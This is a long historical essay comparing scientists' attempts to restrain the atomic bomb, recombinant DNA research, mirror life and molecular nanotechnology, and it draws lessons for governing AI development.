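Unlike the Englishman of 1780, the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the technology he would try to influence. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, saw that it could power a bomb, and spent much of his life trying to influence who would have the bomb and how they would use it. At first, almost nobody else was working on the problem. He also knew Albert Einstein well enough to get him to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about it.

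In 2015, Katja Grace published *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a case study of Szilárd's efforts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had wanted to know whether he really foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk from it. Toby Ord later studied the same events, as did Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. Their accounts differ mainly on how much power the scientists had.

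### The patent and the secrecy campaign

Szilard had fled Berlin for London when he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of the day, had dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine". Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard was at a set of traffic lights when he saw how such power might be possible. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, those two could release four, and the reaction would keep growing.

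Szilard filed a patent in 1934 and wanted the British government to keep it secret. The War Office refused, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936. MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Grace's findings, leaves open whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military, but concludes that the patent did neither. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks he wanted official attention and money for experiments. But nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, and Szilard had a different reaction in mind. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein says that Szilard planned to start with the wrong elements and was not an especially clever experimenter, so the money might have achieved little. Szilard was later glad that he had not begun the search in Britain, because success might have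 given Germany the bomb first.

Otto Hahn discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. The news became public in January 1939, and Szilard then began asking other physicists not to publish anything about chain reactions, so that Germany would not learn of them. Enrico Fermi disagreed but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, and in March and April 1939 his team published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Grace concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

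Silence from the Paris group might not have delayed other physicists for long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew about fission. The campaign for secrecy did better in 1940, when Szilard persuaded American physicists to withhold several important results. Wellerstein considers this Szilard's most important contribution, because it led to a system for screening physics papers that later became part of the government's secrecy regime.

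### Did secrecy slow the German programme?

Two of the withheld results could have helped Germany. One was Fermi's finding that graphite works well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. German researchers rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, most of it from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks the Germans had measured graphite wrongly and that Fermi's silence probably kept them from discovering the error. But Soviet physicists published an accurate result in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed.

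The German measurement may not have been a mistake. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that it was right for German graphite, which contained more impurities than American graphite. Fermi's figures might still have prompted the Germans to look for purer graphite.

The other result was a route to plutonium. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on how to turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could fuel a bomb. Szilard saw that chemists could separate this element from the uranium, a far easier task than extracting uranium's rare explosive isotope, and Turner agreed to delay publication. But in June two other Americans published their discovery of a neighbouring element. According to Popp and colleagues, German scientists learned about the plutonium route from that paper but did almost nothing with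 it. A German army report of February 1942 described the new element as promising, but its technical chapters, which drew on about 140 secret papers, included no work on the element.

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb project. It had a small research programme on reactors, and nobody there worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, did so within days in early 1940 and sent their memorandum to the British government instead of a journal. That may have been the most valuable secret of all, but as refugees from Hitler in a country at war with him, they had reason enough to keep it without Szilard's urging.

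Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have made much difference. That seems right. Secrecy was a sensible precaution in case Germany expanded its programme, but it is hard to name a step it stopped the Germans from taking.

### Did the letter speed up the American programme?

In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, written by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and urging him to support American research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered it that October. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a veteran government scientist. It approved $6,000 for research and took months to pay it. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) reports that an army officer on the committee told Szilard that troop morale, not weapons,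 won wars.

In a further letter that he drafted for Einstein, Szilard even threatened to publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work unless the White House provided more money. The money soon arrived, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*.

The decisive push came from Britain. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum had led the British government to form a committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded the physicist Ernest Lawrence and others to press for action. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research agency, then took the British findings to Roosevelt and secured the money. The United States spent about $15 million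 in the three years after the letter and about $1.8 billion in the following three.

Hargittai repeats the traditional account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that the timetable would have changed much without it, because Sachs already knew about fission, a naval laboratory was looking into it, and some other committee would probably have appeared. He concedes that Briggs's committee may have kept a few scientists from moving to other war work. Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the US government involved, but he also thinks it very unlikely that America would have had a bomb during the war without British help.

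Wellerstein has the better argument about the letter. The letter may even have delayed the bomb, since it led to the committee whose chairman failed to act on the British report. But Frisch and Peierls also wrote out of fear of Germany, so the scientists' fear did help start the Manhattan Project, though not mainly through Szilard.

### Trying to prevent an arms race

By 1944 several scientists were more worried about what would follow the war. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, and to open talks on controlling it. In a memorandum to Roosevelt, quoted in *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that no country could be sure of the others' sincerity until all of them discussed what concessions they would make.

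Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed. Churchill angrily refused, and that September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the proposal, as the CERN Courier recounts. They also resolved to put Bohr under surveillance. Ord points out that the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets, but he is unsure how much it would have helped to avoid the Cold War.

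Szilard's views changed sharply. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that the world's uranium needed strict control, and that politicians would not act "unless high-efficiency atomic bombs have actually been used in this war". The two met for a day that March, and The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* credits the meeting with prompting Bush and his deputy James Conant to propose control policies to Roosevelt. By the spring of 1945, with Germany beaten, Szilard was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan.

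Szilard took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet. Byrnes disliked both the idea and Szilard. In June a group of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard*, Szilard helped write the report, which recommended demonstrating the bomb away from any battlefield to avoid starting an arms race. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered ways to do this and reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender.

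On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to weigh the danger of an arms race and not to use the bomb until Japan knew the terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him. Ord writes that its main effect was to encourage General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

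Success might not have prevented the arms race. Stalin already had a bomb programme, and he expanded it after Hiroshima proved that such weapons worked. A public demonstration would have proved the same thing. The scientists also disagreed about which choice was better for the long run. Most feared that using the bomb would set a precedent, while Teller argued that people who had seen its effects would be more determined to avoid nuclear war. Ord thinks both effects are real and does not know which is stronger.

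The most ambitious attempt to control the bomb came after the war. In September 1945 Bush warned Truman that failing to collaborate internationally would lead to a secret arms race. In March 1946 a committee whose advisers included Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants, so that no country could secretly make a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before controls began, but the United States wanted controls first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

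A study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concluded that better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan, and that success would have required radically different historical circumstances. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, cites the study in a discussion of Burja and Lerangis. If the study is right, almost nobody could have made the plan succeed, even though the outcome mattered enormously and some people knew roughly what they wanted.

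### How much influence the scientists had

Szilard and Bohr had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to heads of government, but officials ignored them. Burja and Lerangis conclude that to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. Palladium contrasts Szilard with Bush, who spent years learning how Washington worked, won Roosevelt's approval for a new research agency in under ten minutes, and left policy to the politicians.

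Ord attributes far more power to individuals. He lists sixteen people who affected the bomb's development or use, and thinks some of them may have shifted its arrival by a year or more. But he warns that the list favours people who turned out to matter. It is therefore weak evidence of how much influence a concerned scientist could have expected to have, which is what someone choosing a career needs to know. Oliphant is still a good counterexample to Burja and Lerangis, since he held no office in Washington and his visit helped change American policy.

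The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the scientists' influence depended on what they asked for. Oliphant urged a government at war to build a powerful weapon. The scientists' calls for secrecy also suited officials once they took the bomb seriously. Bohr, Franck and the petitioners failed when they asked those same officials to share or give up an advantage. Biologists who later called for pauses in their own research had less need to persuade the military.

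The physicists did better in peacetime. Szilard campaigned successfully to move the American nuclear programme from army to civilian control, which Congress approved in 1946. He also helped found several lasting organisations, including the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control during the Cold War. These efforts came too late to prevent the arms race, but they may have made it less dangerous.

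### Racing a bomb that nobody was building

Szilard and his colleagues correctly foresaw that the bomb was possible and would matter enormously, but they overestimated Germany's progress. That error helped create a danger they then spent years trying to contain. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing". Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States would probably not have spent so much on such a speculative weapon, and no bomb would have been ready in 1945.

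The work also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, the project's main weapons laboratory, gave the Soviets detailed plans, and historians often estimate that spying saved them one or two years. Ord concludes that the scientists' technical work did a good deal to speed up Soviet weapons, and that their efforts to influence events did not obviously do good overall. Fear of Germany also nearly produced a second weapon. In 1943 some American scientists worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, so they began working out how to do it themselves. They stopped only after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try.

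The scientists' defence is that they had to act on what they knew. A chemist in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany still had physicists as good as Werner Heisenberg, and its government had begun a secret uranium project in 1939. Frisch later said that the idea was reasonably obvious and that some German had very probably had it too. Ord accepts this defence. Racing slightly increased the chance that Germany would build a bomb, since signs of American work slightly encouraged the German programme, but it reduced the chance that only Hitler would have one, which was the outcome most worth preventing. Founders of some AI companies have since made a similar argument for building a technology they fear.

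Popp and colleagues say that the idea of Hitler's atomic bomb has no credibility, but their own analysis is less absolute. They think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if a determined project had begun around mid-1940. The danger therefore depended partly on whether German officials would decide to start such a project. Nobody in London or New York could have counted on them not to, so the choice to race was reasonable in 1940.

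The fear of a German bomb was harder to defend later in the war, because there was evidence to check. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls read them for the first few years and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Oppenheimer noted that one German paper suggested the Germans did not know a point decisive for the whole American effort, though he warned that the paper might be a deception. Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the programme they feared most.

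By then the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, few of whom could have stopped it, though they could still leave. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944, once it was clear to him that Germany had no bomb project, but almost none of his colleagues followed.

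## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: two pauses called by biologists

In 1974, thirty years after Rotblat left Los Alamos almost alone, a committee of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, and apparently every laboratory did. In 2024 another group of biologists asked that nobody ever build mirror organisms. Both groups wanted to restrain research in their own field, so they could start by persuading colleagues and funders, whereas Szilard and Bohr had needed to persuade governments at war.

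The 1974 pause concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it each time the cell divides and may also make the protein the DNA codes for. Drug companies now produce insulin this way.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces the worry to an experiment by Paul Berg at Stanford. In 1972 Berg's laboratory joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he asked his colleagues about it and then dropped the experiment.

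In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method, which could combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the academy formed a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on the experiments that worried it most, such as giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but even the scientists who thought it unnecessary complied.

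### The Asilomar conference and its guidelines

The moratorium was meant to last until scientists could meet to assess the risks, which they did in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Most of the participants were molecular biologists, but lawyers, officials and many journalists also came. The participants agreed to end the moratorium but keep a few experiments off limits. They sorted the rest by risk, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive in the wild.

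In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these recommendations and made them a condition of its grants. Since the NIH paid for most of the research, nearly all academic biologists had to follow them. Companies didn't have to, but they followed them more rigorously than most universities because they had more money to spend on safety and more to lose from an accident. Fear of lawsuits had also influenced the conference. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if recombinant DNA hurt someone, and this frightened the participants into agreeing on recommendations the next day.

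The hazards turned out to be almost non-existent. Biologists learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. A team at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially in 1979, and by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on the research.

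The moratorium lasted only about seven months, but the guidelines burdened scientists for longer. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard went to Porton Down, a British biological defence site, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the rules demanded maximum containment. The attempt failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. Scientists working with Genentech, a new company, produced human insulin first. They built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated more leniently. The guidelines delayed some scientists and cost them money, but did not stop the technology from reaching patients.

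### Was Asilomar a success?

Grace wrote her study for MIRI, which wanted to know whether Asilomar was a good precedent for work on AI safety. She found that the scientists had achieved nearly all their immediate aims. The moratorium held, the conference reached agreement, and laboratories followed the guidelines. But she also found that no disaster would have happened even without these precautions.

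The precautions could still have been reasonable, because even a small chance of a terrible accident can justify a few months' delay. The scientists who urged caution may not have thought an accident was likely. Experts still disagree about whether those scientists should have known better in 1975.

It is harder to say whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. This halves the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by a month if the organism immediately destroys civilisation. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Extending the moratorium indefinitely would have been safer, but many participants badly wanted to resume their research, and some thought that nobody should ever restrict science.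 Grace doubts that a vague sense of moderate danger would have been enough to overcome this opposition.

One clear benefit of the conference was better laboratory safety in general. Scientists from other fields had been rushing into molecular biology, and their handling of microbes shocked more experienced people. Asilomar forced the newcomers to learn safer methods.

Its critics were more concerned about who made the decisions. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants had considered mainly the experiments they wanted to do, and had ignored misuse and commercial uses. The organisers invited few experts in public health or the environment. They hoped to avoid a vote, but held one when the participants insisted. They won it overwhelmingly, then edited the text. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, but the organisers would not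 publish its view at length. Krimsky suspected that they feared a show of disagreement would invite outsiders to take control.

Many participants did want to avoid regulation, and they largely succeeded, since no federal law followed. MIRI noted when it published the study that whether this was good for society depends on whether scientists or governments should regulate such work. The scientists were not neutral judges of risk. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be.

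Several cities and states adopted their own rules in the late 1970s. The best-known case is Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, where the city council suspended some of the research in 1976. It then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, which allowed the work to go ahead with some extra precautions. This outcome suggests that scientists could have shared more control without research in their field being shut down.

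The organisers also deliberately excluded biological weapons, although one working group recommended an international treaty against military uses. This looks like the more serious omission, because the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but by the time of the conference was secretly building a huge weapons programme, which would later use genetic engineering. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, replied that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may well be right, since molecular biologists could agree on laboratory precautions but had no means of restraining the Soviet military. Baltimore also told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. He thought the attention to recombinant DNA had probably drawn concern away from natural weapons, so the meeting may have done some harm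 by focusing on the wrong danger.

### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

The case for restraint in 2024 rests on a property of molecules that chemists have known about since Louis Pasteur. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, that contain the same atoms. Life builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed units. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares this to gloves, since a left glove won't fit a right hand. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but they can't digest it.

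Mirror-image molecules are useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down and the immune system tends to ignore them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely from right-handed amino acids and given to dialysis patients.

Mirror life would be a living thing in which every such molecule was reversed. It doesn't exist, and evolution can't produce it from existing life, because that would require reversing all of an organism's complex molecules at once. But scientists might eventually build a mirror bacterium, and some had begun early work towards this out of curiosity or in the hope of making mirror drugs cheaply.

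In December 2024, 38 scientists from several fields warned researchers to stop working towards mirror life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. The scientists expect that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise a mirror bacterium or respond to it properly. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It would find less food than its natural counterpart, but having few enemies might make up for this. In the worst case, it would spread worldwide like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

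Adamala and colleagues also did not think anyone could build a mirror bacterium safely. Engineers might make it depend on an artificial nutrient, but it could evolve to live without it, or someone could remove the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics could help some patients, but nobody could treat forests and oceans. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe, that funders should not fund attempts, and that research on useful mirror molecules should continue.

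This argument is more credible because of who made it. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. This is roughly the opposite of the bias Berg and his colleagues noticed.

Still, much of the argument is extrapolation. Experiments show that mirror proteins often fail to provoke antibodies, but nobody has observed how an animal's immune system responds to a whole mirror bacterium. The sharpest doubts came up at a September 2025 workshop held by the US National Academies at the request of a charity that grew out of the *Science* warning. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the microbiologist Karl Thompson said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing and that views on it varied. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from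 making a self-replicating mirror organism. Others pointed out that some right-handed amino acids already occur in nature, and asked whether mirror organisms could survive outside a laboratory.

These doubts matter less than they would for most technologies, because a mirror bacterium would have so few benefits. Chemists can make mirror drugs without one. Even someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that it would spread disastrously would have no good reason to build it. The probability matters much more in deciding whether to restrict earlier research, since those restrictions could prevent the development of useful medicines.

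### From a warning to a ban on funding

Institutions responded quickly. In January 2025 British government advisers held a roundtable on how to separate useful mirror molecules from self-replicating mirror cells. In February scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, with an agenda that now included mirror life, biological weapons and AI. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement there that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the statement's supporters, writing for Think Global Health, added that scientists' self-restraint would not be enough and governments needed to act.

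More meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* contrasts this with the response of Britain's main research funder, which only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

Larger international bodies took up the issue in 2026. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), published in February, warned that mirror life could cause catastrophic harm and would bring few benefits. In March, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has gone further, calling for a worldwide moratorium.

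The strongest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in this category. According to another footnote, stopping such research by everyone in the United States, including those with private funding, would require further legislation. There is also no binding global ban.

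In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report published later that month by the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argued that governments can't wait for an accident before responding, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They advised the United States to work with China above all, to be open about its own research, and to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. This is almost the reverse of what the atomic scientists did when they feared a German bomb.

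Some of this cooperation has begun. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations for governments. One of its four co-chairs, Chenli Liu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed the *Science* warning. In September 2026, the National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting on governance. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection could help limit an outbreak, but Adamala and colleagues expect even good countermeasures to protect only a fraction of what was at risk.

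All this happened within two years of an analysis by a few dozen people, on a danger that nobody had studied thoroughly before. If the danger is real, they achieved an extraordinary amount for such a small group. Perhaps nobody would have built a mirror bacterium anyway, but some laboratories had declared it a goal, so the warning probably made a difference. Another general warning will achieve much less. The remaining gaps are in laws that cover private funding, agreements between rival countries, and experiments that could settle the scientific disputes without creating anything dangerous.

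### Few actors

The scientists at Asilomar worked in a small field where most people depended on the same funder. Grace quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that a voluntary agreement like theirs would be harder to reach today because there are more researchers, fiercer competition and more commercial pressure. The small number of researchers mattered a lot in 1974 because the experiments had become easy.

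Mirror life has instead been held back by how hard it is to create. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create it was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Few groups could attempt it now, but advances in biology are making it easier. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and the *Science* warning had explicitly supported most research of this kind. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI could also make mirror life possible much sooner.

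Kalra and colleagues think someone might still try to create mirror life if they reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism or imagine it would make a usable weapon. Restraint among today's experts therefore gives governments time, but they have to use it to prevent such an attempt.

### A step that people can avoid

The participants at Asilomar could list the experiments that worried them because they already knew how to do them. For mirror life the final step is even clearer, since a self-replicating mirror organism either exists or doesn't. But waiting until someone is about to take that step would be reckless, and scientists disagree about how much earlier to stop.

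Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, told the National Academies workshop that one red line might be the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Joel Schneider, a chemist, replied in effect that large technical hurdles may still lie between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. A line there could also block useful research, since such a ribosome might be a good way to make mirror drugs. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* describes a meeting in Geneva where Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. That seems sensible, but someone still has to choose the lines. The Singapore hosts suggest adding scrutiny gradually as research gets closer to a complete organism.

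Mirror life also shows when early work can be useful. Grace found that Asilomar was a poor precedent for preparing far ahead, because the participants were occupied with risks they already faced. The mirror life scientists acted a decade or more in advance. They could do so because the danger they described comes from the reversed handedness of the molecules, which any mirror bacterium will have, however it is built. When a technology's dangers depend on its detailed design, people can know much less about them in advance.

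### What restraint costs

Recombinant DNA had enormous benefits, and everyone at Asilomar expected to resume the research, so they gave up only months of work. The US Congress later considered banning some of the research, but Berg recalls that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. He concluded that scientists should find common cause with the public before companies become involved.

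A permanent ban on mirror life is plausible because society would give up so little. The two cases also show that a technology's importance can differ from the priority of working on its risks. Recombinant DNA transformed medicine, but the people who worked hardest on its early risks were guarding against hazards that barely existed. Mirror bacteria would probably add almost nothing to the economy, yet preventing them may be among the best things a biologist could have worked on in 2024.

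### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Only the first condition holds for AI, and only partly. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, but they compete for customers and investors, others follow close behind, and no single funder can set terms for all of them as the NIH did for biologists. Governments also want AI for their armed forces. In some ways, AI has become more like the Asilomar case since Grace compared the two in 2015. She wrote then that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk and that most of those efforts concerned dangers at least fifteen years off. Many prominent AI researchers now warn of the risk themselves and expect the dangers much sooner.

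The other two conditions are mostly missing. Nobody has found a component that a dangerous AI system needs and a useful one can do without. People have proposed stopping before AI can improve itself, but that ability could develop gradually from tools programmers already use. A permanent ban on advanced AI would sacrifice medical research, wealth and much else that people want, so its supporters have to show that the danger is large enough to justify the loss.

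A temporary pause, which some people have proposed for AI, would sacrifice less and would be closer to Asilomar. But the biologists could end their pause after seven months partly because their guidelines could draw on what microbiologists already knew about containing dangerous germs. AI researchers don't yet have a reliable way to verify that a very capable system is safe, so a pause of the same length might end with little to put in the guidelines. Restraint looks more achievable for narrow uses of AI, such as training a model specifically to design dangerous pathogens, which most developers could give up with almost no loss.

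## Molecular nanotechnology: early work on a technology that has not arrived

The scientists who warned about mirror life acted a decade or more ahead of the danger, and people who worry about molecular nanotechnology have been early by much longer. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would bond atoms into chosen patterns. Assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. Drexler expected them within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, but 40 years after the book came out nobody has built one.

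The book made "nanotechnology" a familiar word, although Kaiser (2006) notes in *Notes toward a Nanotech Timeline* that a Japanese researcher had used it in the mid-1970s. Drexler's later and more careful proposal is atomically precise manufacturing, in which nanoscale machines build products with every atom in a planned place. The system would look more like a factory than a swarm. Tiny machines would bring reactive molecules together with an accuracy of about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, so that they bond only where the design requires. Successively larger machines would join the pieces into bigger ones, up to the size of a laptop.

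These factories would also have to make more factories. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms. A machine that placed two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would need about 800 million years to assemble that gram. Useful production would therefore take an enormous number of machines working at once, and the cheapest way to get them is to have machines build them. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that such a production system could double itself in under three hours.

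Some people understandably thought molecular nanotechnology would be the decisive technology of the century, because it promised cheap goods, far better computers and medical devices small enough to work on single cells. It might also have let a country or a terrorist group make cheap weapons in quantity from common materials. The most famous fear was "grey goo", in which self-replicating machines consume the living world to make copies of themselves. At a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, the participants' median guess was a 5% chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI. *Why won't nanotech kill us all* observes that hardly anyone talks about the danger today.

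Someone in 1990 could have replaced "AI" with "nanotechnology" in Garfinkel's three premises and found each of them plausible. A few people did find them plausible, and devoted much of their careers to nanotechnology.

### Rules for machines that nobody had built

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for the technology. In 1999 the institute helped organise a workshop in California where participants drafted safety guidelines for developers, modelled partly on the recombinant DNA rules. Under the guidelines, developers were never to build a machine that could copy itself in the natural environment. Any machine that copied itself in a laboratory should depend on something absent from nature, such as an artificial fuel, and should not be able to evolve.

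This was sensible advice, and it took few resources to produce. But nobody has yet had a self-replicating machine to apply it to, and Drexler came to think the danger it addressed was less urgent than others. He told Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, that grey goo could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design it deliberately. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought other risks were more likely and would come sooner. Phoenix mentioned an arms race and the possibility that one country would use force to stop another from getting the technology, and voluntary guidelines for careful engineers do little about either.

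### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would have "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". To control a chemical reaction, it would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, and fingers made of atoms would be too thick to fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them where it needed to.

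Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that the ribosomes in living cells assemble proteins precisely without them. In their 2003 exchange of open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that ribosomes need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said his machines would work without water, by mechanically guiding reactive molecules into place. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the exchange had settled the question.

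Ribosomes show that nanoscale machines can assemble small molecules into precise products, which is good evidence for part of Drexler's case. But the economic and military predictions depend on stiff, fast machines that work in a vacuum and make a wide range of goods cheaply, and ribosomes don't show that anyone could build those.

Official reviews didn't resolve this either. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies spent four pages on the subject. It identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict such a system's speed, error rate or range of products, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. However, Open Philanthropy notes that the society devoted only two pages to related ideas and seemed to be criticising the assemblers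 Drexler described in 1986 rather than his later proposal.

### Where the money went

Governments spent heavily on work called nanotechnology. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and the 2015 federal budget gave it more than $1.5 billion. The initiative supported work on new materials, electronics and many other things at very small scales, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing. The Foresight Institute complained in its post *New strategic plan for U.S. Nanotechnology Initiative* that the planners discussed borrowing from biology but seemed to have nothing on precise factories that went beyond biology.

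Drexler (2024) writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that others "hijacked" the word "nanotechnology" to fund research into nanomaterials. He also blames slow progress on a lack of agreement on whether the technology is feasible and how to develop it. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard.

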